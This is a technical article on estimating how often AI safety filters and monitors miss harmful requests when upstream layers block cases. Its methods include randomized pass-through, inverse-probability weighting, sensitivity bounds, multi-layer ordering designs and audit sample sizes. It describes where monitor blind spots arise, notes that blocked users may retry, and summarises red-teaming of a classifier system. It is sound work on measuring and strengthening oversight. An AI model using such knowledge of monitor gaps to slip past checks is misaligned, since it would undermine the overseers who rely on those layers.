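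The bounds were still narrow enough to show that following the PSA alone would lead to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. When the outcome was new crimes, the researchers could conclude that the judge was better than the PSA if a false alarm is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA was not shown to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. In the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. They also used the same records to assess Llama 3, an older language model that had no part in the trial, and found that following it would also have led to more unnecessary bail.

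A safety team will usually be at the low end of these ratios, because helping someone make a nerve agent is far worse than refusing a harmless question. Assigning no loss to false alarms (ℓ01 = 0) still leaves uncertainty of width Pr(D = 1, A = 0), because the unseen cases might be misses.

### Filters and monitors as live and offline systems

An operator can run two complete sets of layers live, each on a random half of its accounts, and audit what each set lets through. It doesn't need to label anything that either set blocks.

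Suppose that, per 100,000 requests, the current layers let through 100 harmful ones, as in the running example, and the layers with the looser filter let through 140, along with 500 more harmless requests than the current layers do. The looser filter then causes 40 more misses and 500 fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is less than 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The operator also learns that the joint miss rate is 1.4 times as high with the looser filter, since both halves of the traffic contain the same share of harmful requests, but still can't tell what the monitor's miss rate would be on full traffic.

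The comparison depends on assumptions that are easier to defend for court cases than for requests to an AI. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the outcome depends only on the decision and not on which system made it, which is plausible if arrested people don't know whether the judge saw the PSA. They also assume that the treatment of one case doesn't affect another, and they used only first arrests to make this more credible. But a blocked user may reword the request and try again. Assigning whole accounts to one set of layers keeps the retries in the same half, but the operator should then compare totals per account, with the account as the unit of the trial.

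A new filter that reads prompts makes a good offline system, because the operator can run it on stored prompts. When harm depends on the model's response, the uncertain cases are the prompts that the current filters block and the new one would pass, because the model never answered them. Unlike a lender, the operator can rerun both live filters on every prompt and find exactly where they overlap, so the only unknown cases are those that the new filter would pass and both live filters block. D'Amour describes this smaller set as ideal but out of reach with human decision-makers. The set shrinks most when the two live filters are of different kinds. If they are two thresholds on one score, the stricter one passes nothing that the looser one blocks.

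The bail study is a worse fit for a monitor that reads responses, because the operator can't run that monitor on a blocked request. In the bail study, A was known for every case and only the outcome was missing, but here both are missing for blocked requests. To compare the monitor alone with the filter and monitor together, the operator must treat every blocked case as uncertain. The width can then be as large as (1 + ℓ01) P(F = 1), where P(F = 1) is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks.

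Error cost counts misses as a share of all cases, while a miss rate counts them as a share of harmful cases. If the operator can't tell which blocked cases were harmful, the total number of harmful cases is also unknown.

### Limiting how far unseen cases can differ

Worst-case bounds allow the unseen cases to be completely unlike the seen ones. At the other extreme, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, assume that unseen cases behave like seen ones with the same recorded features. In sensitivity analysis, which falls between these extremes, the analyst limits how far seen and unseen cases can differ, calculates the resulting range of miss rates, and then relaxes the limit to see how quickly the range grows.

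*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general version and tries it on 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. Applicants who didn't take out a loan may have differed from borrowers in ways the bank never recorded, such as having a better offer elsewhere.

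The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan would have been at least as likely to default as similar borrowers, and at most Γ (gamma) times as likely. A benchmark credit score's mean squared error was 0.143 with Γ = 1 and could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182 with Γ = 2. Its AUC was 0.637 with Γ = 1 and could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 with Γ = 1.5.

They also calculated how large Γ must be before a conclusion fails. Among borrowers, the score's error was 0.169 for incomes below the median and 0.136 for incomes above it. The ranges for all applicants in the two income groups began to overlap only when Γ reached 1.69. Anyone who doubts the gap would therefore have to argue that applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

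The equivalent assumption for the monitor in the running example is that its miss rate on blocked requests lies between 50%/Γ and 50% × Γ, capped at 100%. With Γ = 1, the full-traffic miss rate is exactly 50%. With Γ = 1.5, it lies between 36.7% and 70%, and with Γ = 2, between 30% and 90%. None of these includes the true rate of 18%. The monitor misses 10% of the blocked requests and 50% of the passed ones, so the range includes the true rate only if Γ is at least 5.

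A value that seems cautious in lending can therefore be far too small for a filter, because a filter separates cases by the features that make them easy to recognise. The operator could have seen this problem in the looser filter's log. The monitor missed 13.3% of the 300 newly passed requests, compared with 50% before, which is already a 3.75-fold difference.

The operator can avoid choosing Γ by working backward from a decision. Suppose the operator would tolerate a miss rate of up to 25% on full traffic. The monitor could then miss 250 harmful requests, including 150 of the 800 blocked ones (18.75%). The operator has to judge whether the monitor's miss rate is at least 2.7 times lower on blocked requests than on passed ones. People who know the filter can discuss that ratio more usefully than they can guess the miss rate itself.

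Rambachan and colleagues get narrower ranges by comparing applicants with similar features. This requires overlap, meaning that some applicants with the same features are accepted and others are rejected. A filter with a fixed threshold rules out overlap because it treats all cases with the same score alike. The operator has to either leave the score out of the features or compare cases on opposite sides of the threshold, and either choice requires a larger Γ.

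### Comparing systems that share the same unknowns

The ranges of possible miss rates for two systems can overlap almost completely even when one system is certainly better. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) address this problem in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, for algorithms judged on both accuracy and fairness. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other does at least as well on accuracy for each of two groups and on fairness between them, and better on at least one of these. Missing outcomes make every algorithm's performance uncertain, so Liu and colleagues require the same assumed outcomes to be used for all of them.

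For one pair of accuracy and fairness measures, it is possible to test whether any set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the accuracy-fairness frontier. If none would, one can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Finding the exact frontier requires assuming that seen and unseen cases with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes, and that cases with any given features have some chance of being seen (overlap).

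The same reasoning works for monitors. Suppose a developer adds a rule to the monitor in the running example that can only create new flags, and the rule catches 30 of the 100 harmful requests that the monitor had missed. The rule lowers the full-traffic miss rate by at least 3 percentage points, whatever the monitor would have done with the 800 blocked requests, because the new version would catch every blocked request that the old one would have caught. This holds even though the range for the full-traffic miss rate only moves from 10–90% to 7–87%.

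## How does randomized pass-through measure a monitor's miss rate?

To get a single figure instead of a range, an operator has to let the monitor see some of the requests that the filter would have blocked. The payment company Stripe did the equivalent with suspected card fraud, as Michael Manapat, then a manager there, explained in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018).

Stripe used a model to score every payment for fraud risk and blocked payments that scored above 50. A year later, Stripe trained a new model with the same method, features and amount of data. The new model did much worse, first on test data and then on live payments.

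The first model had spent the year blocking fraud, and a blocked payment never leads to a complaint from the cardholder. The new model could therefore learn only from fraud that the old one had let through. Manapat says that fraudsters do change their tactics, as people often assume in such cases, but that this wasn't the reason for such a large drop. In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat had already warned that blocking fraud biases new models towards the fraud that gets through. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk from Stripe, describes such models as "forgetting" how to detect the fraud that was blocked. The retrained monitor described earlier runs the same risk.

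### Releasing one blocked payment in twenty

Stripe's remedy was to choose 5% of the payments it would have blocked, at random, and let them proceed. Manapat illustrates the calculation with a million invented payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed to proceed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Of these, legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |

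Each payment scoring above 50 had a 1 in 20 chance of release, so each released payment represents 20. The 4,000 released frauds therefore represent about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000 high-scoring payments. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, which makes about 90,000 in all. The model's recall, the share of fraud it catches, is 80,000/90,000, or about 89%, and its miss rate is about 11%. An analyst who forgot to count each released payment as 20 would find only 4,000 of 14,000 frauds above the threshold and put the recall at 29%.

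The released payments also improve the next model. Stripe trains on every payment it allowed and weights each released one by 20, so that the training data resemble the payments it would have seen without blocking.

Real fraud is much rarer than the 90 in 1,000 payments in this example. Stripe's *How we built it*, a later account by one of its engineers, puts it at about one in 1,000, so a real release of the same size would turn up far fewer frauds.

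### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe would lose money and learn little by releasing it. A payment that scores 51 could be fraudulent or legitimate. Stripe therefore made the chance of release fall as the score rose, from perhaps 30% just above the threshold to one in several thousand at the top. Manapat compares this to a budget. If the risk team will tolerate $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month, it should spend most of that money on payments where the model's prediction is least certain.

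The weights now differ from payment to payment. Manapat shows how to use them with four payments that Stripe allowed, two of which it would normally have blocked:

| Score | Chance of being allowed | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| 60 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Fraud |

With the threshold at 50, the model would block the last two payments, which have a total weight of 9. Fraud accounts for 5 of that 9, so the precision (the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent) is 5/9. The two frauds weigh 6 in total, of which the model catches 5, so the recall is 5/6. Changing the threshold means repeating the same sums with the same log:

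| Block payments scoring above | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6/10 | 6/6 |
| 50 | 5/9 | 5/6 |
| 62 | 5/5 | 5/6 |

Stripe can also evaluate a new model this way, by scoring the old payments with it. It can reuse one randomized log for any number of candidate models, whereas an ordinary live experiment compares only the versions that are running.

Four payments are far too few for a reliable estimate, and very small release probabilities make the estimate unstable even with a large log. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release has a weight of 10,000, so Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

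### Weights and the probabilities behind them

Stripe borrowed the method from online advertising. It works for any system that chooses between actions when only the chosen action's result can be observed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, applied it to spelling correction in a commercial search engine. For each decision, they logged the situation, the action, the outcome and the probability that the system would choose that action.

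The equivalent record for a safety monitor would contain:

- the request, with any earlier conversation the layers used
- the filter's score and the action it would normally have taken
- the probability of release, and whether the system released the request
- the model's response and the monitor's verdict
- the version of each layer

Production systems already store some of this data. *Persona Guardrail*, for example, records the decision and the policy version for every interaction. It keeps only samples of the raw content and deletes them on a schedule, so an operator with similar rules would have to label the released requests before their text is deleted. The system needs to log the release probability when it makes the decision, because the probability could be impossible to reconstruct if the release rule later changes.

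Let Hᵢ = 1 if request i is harmful and Mᵢ = 1 if the monitor flags it, as before. Let Rᵢ = 1 if the request actually reached the monitor, and let qᵢ be the probability that it would. A request that the filter passes has qᵢ = 1, and a blocked one with a 5% chance of release has qᵢ = 0.05. The estimated number of harmful requests that the monitor would miss on full traffic is then

estimated misses = Σ Rᵢ Hᵢ(1 − Mᵢ)/qᵢ.

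This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and 1/qᵢ is the inverse-probability weight. Rᵢ equals 1 with probability qᵢ, so Rᵢ/qᵢ is 1 on average. A harmful request that the monitor would miss therefore adds 1 to the total on average, although in any one run, one with qᵢ = 0.05 adds either 20 or 0. The estimate is unbiased for any filter, as long as no qᵢ is zero.

That last condition is called overlap. A filter with a fixed threshold violates it because blocked requests have no chance of reaching the monitor. Random release restores overlap by giving each blocked request a 5% chance of reaching it.

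Randomization also solves the problem with weighting by the ECG alone, which failed because doctors had other reasons for ordering a test. Here a random number generator chooses which requests reach the monitor, using a probability the operator set. Any hidden differences between those requests and similar ones that don't reach the monitor are therefore due to chance.

If an operator decides that some requests are too dangerous to release at all, overlap fails for those requests and the worst-case bounds from the previous section apply to them. In the running example, if the operator never released 100 of the 800 harmful requests that the filter blocks, the range for the full-traffic miss rate would be 10 percentage points wide, even with perfect information about the rest.

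The estimate depends on the logged probabilities being correct, and Li and colleagues found that checking them was one of the most important and sometimes most difficult steps. One of their tests is easy to adapt here. Among requests that the filter would block, the average of R/q + (1 − R)/(1 − q) should be close to 2, where q is the logged probability of release and R is 1 if the request was released and 0 if it was blocked. With a 5% release rate, each released request contributes 20 and each blocked one about 1.05, which gives an average of 2. If a bug caused the system to release only 4%, the average would fall to about 1.81. An operator who missed the bug would estimate that the filter had blocked 640 harmful requests instead of 800.

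### Filling in the missing row

In the running example, the operator releases a random 5% of everything the filter would block. This includes about 40 of the 800 harmful requests. The monitor catches 36 of them and misses 4, and each of these stands for 20:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter would block, released | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Filter would block, weighted | 720 | 80 | 800 |
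| Filter passes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Estimated total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The full-traffic miss rate is 180/1,000, or 18%. Combining the released and passed requests without weighting them would give 104 misses out of 240, or 43%.

The operator now has estimates for the two cells that could not be filled from the log, 720 and 80. It can use them to calculate the correlation between the layers' misses (0.42) instead of assuming that it is zero. By these estimates, the monitor misses 10% of what the filter blocks and 50% of what the filter passes, a difference that the operator had to guess in the sensitivity analysis.

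Randomized pass-through also makes it easier to judge a replacement filter. The operator runs the new filter on the stored prompts of the requests that the monitor missed. Suppose it would have blocked 70 of the 100 misses among the passed requests and 3 of the 4 among the released ones. That leaves 30 requests with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 20, so the new filter and the old monitor would together let through about 50 harmful requests in 1,000. Without the release, the operator would know about the 30 but not the 20. Even if the operator knew that the monitor would miss 80 of the blocked requests, the total could be anywhere from 30 to 110, depending on how many of those 80 the new filter also blocked.

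When Stripe lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder usually complains within a couple of months, and that complaint supplies the label. A safety team that releases a request to a monitor gets a response and a verdict, but someone still has to decide whether the case was harmful. The 100 misses among passed requests also have to come from an audit of unflagged traffic, as before. If the operator labels only a random share of the requests that reached the monitor, it must also divide each weight by that share.

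Pinterest uses this kind of weighting to audit items that its moderation model passes. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which checks images and text for low-quality content after simpler models have handled the easy cases. Items that score above a threshold go to human reviewers. The rest pass automatically, and people label only a sample of them. Pinterest stores each item's probability of audit, weights the labels by one over that probability, and estimates a miss rate of about 13%. This live system logs the data that the weighting needs, but it samples items that the model passed, whereas pass-through samples requests that a filter would have blocked.

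The 18% applies to the requests that people send while the filter is running. If the filter were removed for everyone, users would notice and might write different requests, which can't be predicted from a small random release. One user's requests are also not independent, because users retry. For this reason, Manapat suggests releasing or blocking a customer's whole payment session.

### When chance releases too many

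A 5% release will seldom include exactly 40 of the 800 harmful requests. Suppose it includes 48, of which the monitor catches 43 and misses 5. Suppose also that the operator already knows from labelled prompts that there are 1,000 harmful requests in all. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is then 5 × 20 + 100 = 200 misses, or 20%. The same method gives 43 × 20 + 100 = 960 catches, or 96%, so the two estimated rates add up to 116%.

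The usual fix is to divide by the total weight of the harmful requests observed instead of by their true number:

miss rate = Σ Rᵢ Hᵢ(1 − Mᵢ)/qᵢ ÷ Σ Rᵢ Hᵢ/qᵢ.

This is the normalised form, or Hájek estimator. The total weight is 200 + 48 × 20 = 1,160, so the miss rate is 200/1,160, or 17.2%, and the catch rate is 82.8%. Manapat's precision and recall are normalised the same way. His slides show that the log behind his table contained six payments, two of them blocked. The four payments with outcomes, however, have a total weight of 11.

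Normalising introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows, but it usually makes the estimate vary less. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) explains part of the reason. When more cases than expected happen to be released, the numerator and denominator both rise, so their errors partly cancel. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) adds that this improvement is common but not guaranteed.

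The choice of whether to normalise matters more when an analyst compares many things with different probabilities. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) measures how useful each stored memory is to a language model by inserting memories at random, with known probabilities. Without normalisation, a memory's estimated usefulness was correlated with how easy it was to retrieve, and the correlation was 0.12 on one benchmark and 0.29 on another. Normalisation brought both correlations close to zero.

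An operator who knows that the filter blocked 800 harmful requests can get an even better estimate by normalising the blocked requests separately. The monitor missed 5 of the 48 released requests, which scales up to about 83 of the 800. Adding the 100 misses among the passed requests gives a miss rate of 18.3%. The normalised form is the natural choice when nobody has labelled all the blocked requests, because the true number of harmful requests is then unknown.

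### Adding a prediction

Weighting uses only the released requests, but the operator has the prompts of all 800 blocked requests and could train a model to predict which of them the monitor would miss. Such predictions are risky as the only evidence, but the operator can use the randomly released requests to check them and correct for their errors.

Let gᵢ be the predicted probability that the monitor would miss request i. Summing over the harmful requests that the filter would block,

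estimated misses = Σ gᵢ + Σ Rᵢ[(1 − Mᵢ) − gᵢ]/qᵢ.

The first sum is the predicted number of misses across all 800 requests. The second takes the difference between actual and predicted misses on the released requests and scales it up. For example, an operator who carries over the 50% miss rate from the ordinary log would predict 400 misses. If the release includes 40 harmful requests, the prediction for them is 20 misses, but the monitor misses only 4. The correction is −16 × 20, or −320, which brings the estimate to the right answer of 80 even though the original prediction was far too high.

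This method is called doubly robust estimation. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that it has no bias if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, and that when both are wrong, its bias is the average product of the two errors. In the bug described earlier, the system releases 4% of blocked requests but logs the probability as 5%. Weighting alone would then give 64 misses on average, when the true number is 80. A model that predicts a miss rate of 5% for every blocked request, when the true rate is 10%, would give 40. Combining the two would give 72 on average, which is closer to 80 than either estimate alone.

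Where the operator controls the release and has checked the log, the probabilities should be right, so there is no bias to remove and the benefit is a less noisy estimate. In the earlier example of an unlucky release, with 48 harmful requests and 5 misses, weighting gives 100 misses among the blocked requests. With an accurate prediction of 10%, the doubly robust estimate is 80 + (5 − 4.8) × 20, or 84. With the 50% prediction, it is 400 + (5 − 24) × 20, or 20. Both would average 80 over many releases, but the bad prediction makes individual estimates noisier than plain weighting does. The predictions are worth testing on some released requests before they are relied on for the rest.

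Dudík and colleagues compared the three approaches on nine public data sets with known answers. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome for each example and repeated this 500 times. Prediction alone had by far the largest bias. Weighting and the doubly robust method had essentially no bias, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighting estimates.

Language models can also predict human labels for the same purpose. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate everything and experts rate a sample. The model's ratings may be systematically wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this with judges that were biased, judges that made largely the same mistakes, and judges whose signal was reversed on about 8% of cases. The confidence intervals remained valid each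 time because cases were randomly selected for human audit with known probabilities. The judges' quality affected only how many human labels the method needed.

In some experiments in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), collecting more labels where a model was unsure reduced the number needed by over 80% compared with standard methods. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) cites the best rule for estimating an average, which is to sample each kind of case in proportion to the typical size of the prediction error. This supports Stripe's decision to release more payments near the threshold. For a monitor, however, the relevant uncertainty is whether it would miss a harmful request, and the filter's score is only a rough guide to that. If the monitor misses half of one kind of harmful request and a tenth of another, the typical errors are 0.5 and 0.3, so the rule gives release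 rates in a ratio of 5 to 3, even if the filter is equally certain about both kinds.

Companies that never recorded the probabilities lose this protection. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's advertising system, where several stages decide which advertisement a person sees. Later steps such as caching change the result without leaving a record, so no one can calculate the chance that a given advertisement would appear. The paper relies mainly on a prediction model, trained to concentrate on the kinds of advertisement that new versions of the system would show. When a new version would show too many advertisements unlike any in the log, the paper recommends a live experiment instead. A layered safeguard could have the same problem if, for example, an undocumented rule blocked some of the requests that the operator thought it had released.

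### Three or more layers

If a third layer sits behind the monitor and the monitor blocks whatever it flags, then to measure the third layer on full traffic, the operator needs it to see requests that both earlier layers would stop. About 720 of the 1,000 harmful requests are in this group.

If each layer independently releases 5% of its blocks, a request that the first two layers would both block reaches the third with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. On average, only 1.8 of the 720 would get there. A request that the first three layers would all block has a one in 8,000 chance of reaching a fourth. Researchers who evaluate ranked lists have had the same problem because their weights also multiply from one position to the next. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under the Cascade Behavior Model* (2022) notes that the estimates can become very noisy for long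 lists and adds a prediction model to reduce the noise.

A simpler solution is to make a single random draw before the first layer runs, selecting 5% of requests on which every layer records its verdict without blocking. About 36 of the 720 then reach the third layer, each with a weight of 20, and the operator sees all three verdicts on the same request. Independent draws would have to release about 22% at each layer to get as many to the third layer, and would release far more of the requests that only one layer catches. With a single draw, though, no layer can stop a selected request, so the operator needs another way to keep harmful results from reaching anyone.

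In any of these designs, qᵢ for a given layer is the probability that the operator suspends every earlier layer that would have blocked request i. If no earlier layer would have blocked it, qᵢ is 1.

The timing of the draw also limits what the probability can depend on. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) describes the same structure in hiring, where each stage reveals new information about the candidates who get that far. A single draw at the start happens before the model responds, so its probability can't depend on the response. If the operator instead makes a separate draw at each layer, the probability can depend on everything known by then, so the operator could release fewer requests once the model's response looks dangerous.

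Some layers can't record a verdict without affecting the request. A layer that rewrites the prompt, like some of those that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, has to be switched off entirely. The operator then can't tell whether the layer would have blocked the request, and so whether the request's weight should be 1 or 20. The operator can instead calculate the miss rate without weights by using only the traffic for which the layer was off. If the operator switches the filter off for a random 5% of all requests in the running example, the monitor receives about 50 harmful ones and misses 9 of them, a miss rate of 18%.

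Skipping one layer at a time shows how much each adds to the stack. It can't show how the third layer handles requests that the first two would both block, because at least one of those two is always on. The operator must sometimes skip both to measure that.

Running the monitor before the filter is the most attractive design where possible, because it releases nothing that either layer would have stopped. Suppose the monitor in the running example can read prompts, and the operator sends a random 10% of traffic to it first. The monitor flags 82 of the roughly 100 harmful requests in that sample. The filter then blocks 8 of the 18 that the monitor missed, and 10 get through, the same share as before. The monitor's miss rate on full traffic is therefore 18%.

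Using both orders also fills in the whole table. The normal order shows that the filter misses 20% of harmful requests and that both layers miss 10%. The reversed order shows that the monitor misses 18%. By subtraction, 8% get past the monitor but not the filter, 10% get past the filter but not the monitor, and both layers would catch the remaining 72%.

With three layers A, B and C, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are enough. Each layer comes first in one order, and each pair fills the first two positions in one order, so the operator learns what share of harmful requests gets past each layer, each pair and all three. Those shares determine how often each combination of catches and misses occurs. Four layers need at least six orders, because there are six pairs and each order can begin with only one of them.

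If an operator uses all six orders of three layers equally often, the weight for a request that meets A and B before C has to account for both ABC and BAC. Each order has a probability of 1/6, so their combined probability is 1/3 and the weight is 3. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie and He, 2026) studies this problem for recommendation systems that pick a set of items one by one. When only the final set matters, its probability is the sum over every order that could have produced it, and the paper gives a method for computing that sum without listing every order.

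The designs differ greatly in how often the third of three layers sees a request that the other two would both block:

| Design | Chance that the third layer judges it |
|---|---|
| Each layer independently releases 5% | 0.25% |
| One draw suspends all blocking for 5% of requests | 5% |
| The operator skips at most one layer | 0% |
| All six orders, equally often | 33% |

Reordering works only if each layer gives the same verdict in any position, which rules out layers that alter the text. Human reviewers can go first on only a small amount of traffic, and an expensive classifier costs more when it has to process everything. A monitor that checks responses can come before a prompt filter only if the model answers every prompt and the system withholds each answer until the filter has run.

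### What AI developers have published

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a design that randomly releases blocked requests to measure a later layer. It is also unclear whether Stripe still releases blocked payments, since its later engineering account doesn't mention doing so.

The gap is understandable. A monitor that reads prompts can be rerun on stored ones, so its developer doesn't need to let blocked requests through. Where letting them through would help, a company may be reluctant to disclose that it allows a small share of weapons requests past its first filter, particularly to people who might keep trying until one gets through.

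Among developers' published systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ comes closest to this. Besides the month of shadow running, Cunningham and colleagues report about 1,700 hours of attacks by testers, who made some 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. This testing is good evidence of how well the whole system resists determined attackers, but it doesn't measure the second classifier's miss rate on the ordinary exchanges that the probe never sent it.

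The random sample of low-scoring exchanges suggested earlier would have been easy to add during shadow running. At a rate of 0.1%, the second classifier would have judged about 945 more exchanges in every million, each with a weight of 1,000. But if 1,000 of the unescalated exchanges in that million had been harmful, the sample would have contained only one of them on average.

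## How many cases must be passed through, audited and labelled?

In the running example, releasing 5% of blocked requests gives the operator about 40 harmful ones, of which the monitor misses 4. The estimated miss rate of 10% on blocked requests therefore depends on only four misses, and another random 5% could easily have contained two or six. The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many harmful cases the operator sees, so it would be no better with 40 such cases from a hundred million requests.

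### Precision from 40 released requests

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in the sampling. For a miss rate p estimated from n equally weighted harmful requests, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.1 and n = 40, this comes to 4.7 percentage points. Blocked requests make up 80% of the harmful ones, so the standard error of the full-traffic miss rate is 0.8 × 4.7, or 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is about 11% to 25%.

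With only four misses, a symmetrical interval is a poor approximation. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small counts, runs from 4% to 23% for the blocked requests, which gives about 13% to 28% for full traffic. That is far narrower than the range of 10% to 90% obtained from the log alone, but an operator who tolerates a miss rate of up to 25% still can't be confident that the monitor meets that target.

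Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many harmful requests:

| Harmful blocked requests released | Traffic needed at a 5% release | Standard error, blocked requests | Standard error, full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100,000 | 4.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 160 | 400,000 | 2.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 640 | 1.6 million | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 4,000 | 10 million | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |

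Comparing two monitors takes more cases than measuring one. Suppose the current version misses 10% of blocked harmful requests and a new version misses 5%. If each version sees different requests, the operator needs about 430 released harmful requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The operator usually needs fewer if both versions see the same requests.

The formula also assumes the requests are independent. If the 40 came from ten users who each tried four near-identical prompts, the operator would have closer to ten observations than 40, and the standard error on blocked requests could be as high as 9.5 points.

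### When a few cases carry most of the weight

Suppose the operator copies Stripe and releases fewer of the requests that the filter scores highest. Of the 800 blocked harmful requests, 400 have moderate scores and a 9% chance of release, and 400 have extreme scores and a 1% chance. The release still contains about 40 harmful requests, but they have unequal weights. The 36 with moderate scores have a weight of about 11 each. The four with extreme scores have a weight of 100 each, so together they represent half of the 800 blocked harmful requests. Each of those four that the monitor misses adds 12.5 percentage points to the estimated miss rate on blocked requests.

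Survey statisticians describe this loss of precision with Kish's effective sample size,

(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²,

where aᵢ is the weight of case i. The result is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. Here it is about 14, so the standard error on blocked requests is 7.9 points instead of 4.7. The operator may think this a fair price for releasing fewer of the most dangerous requests.

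The same thing happened in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built scanners, which are language models that read transcripts of agents taking standard tests and flag flaws in the tests. One scanner looked for unclear instructions about answer format. Human reviewers confirmed 20 such flaws in their labelled sample, and the scanner had flagged 14 of them, which suggests a sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) of 70%. After weighting, the estimate was 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%.

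The weighted figure is the right one to report, because the team deliberately labelled a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. But weighting makes the six flaws the scanner missed account for three quarters of the total weight. On average, each represents seven times as many transcripts as a flaw the scanner caught, so one more or one fewer missed flaw would have changed the result a great deal.

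### Harmful requests that no layer flagged

Pass-through doesn't reveal the 100 harmful requests that got past both layers, so the operator still has to audit the unflagged traffic. If neither layer raises any false alarms, that traffic is 99,100 requests, of which about 1 in 990 is harmful.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 requests would contain no harmful ones. Such a sample still puts an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is r, the chance that n random requests include no harmful ones is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So when n random requests include no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

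If a sample of 1,000 contains no harmful requests, the limit is 0.3%, or about 297 harmful requests among the 99,100. The layers caught another 900, so labelling the 1,000 requests would establish only that the joint miss rate is at most 297/1,197, or about 25%.

Random audits are impractical when harms are very rare. To show that fewer than one unflagged request in a million is harmful, the operator would need to label three million and find none harmful. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

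The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case they read. If they recognise only a share s, the limit rises to about 3/(ns). Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts a team must check without finding a flaw to rule out a flaw rate above 5%. The team would need about 60 transcripts if reviewers catch every flaw, about 75 if they catch 80%, and about 120 if they catch half.

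An audit that does find harmful requests adds uncertainty to the miss rates. Suppose the operator labels 10% of the unflagged traffic, or 9,910 requests, and finds ten harmful ones. The estimated number of harmful requests in all the unflagged traffic is then 100, with a standard error of about 30. The joint miss rate is 10%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The standard error of the full-traffic miss rate also rises, from 3.8 points to about 4.5, because the earlier figure treated the 100 misses as known.

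### Sampling by risk score

Reading 990 harmless requests to find one harmful one is a poor use of reviewers' time. The usual remedy is to label more of the cases that look risky, then correct for the uneven sampling with inverse-probability weights.

Suppose a risk score picks out 5,000 of the 99,100 unflagged requests, and these contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The other 94,100 requests contain the remaining 20. With a budget of 2,000 labels, the operator could sample at random or take 1,000 from each group:

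| | Random sample | 1,000 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the 5,000 riskiest | about 100 | 1,000 |
| Labels from the other 94,100 | about 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests found, on average | 2 | 16 |
| Standard error of the estimated 100 | 70 | 47 |

Sampling by risk finds eight times as many harmful requests, but the standard error falls by only a third. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 harmful requests that look safe. In about four out of five samples, the operator finds none of them and estimates a total of around 80. In most of the others, the operator finds one, which counts as 94 in the estimate and brings the total to around 174. The best split of the 2,000 labels takes about 630 from the risky group, which is probably fewer than most teams would choose. Even that split lowers the standard error only to 44.

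Pinterest measures harmful content this way every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. It draws each item with probability proportional to

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

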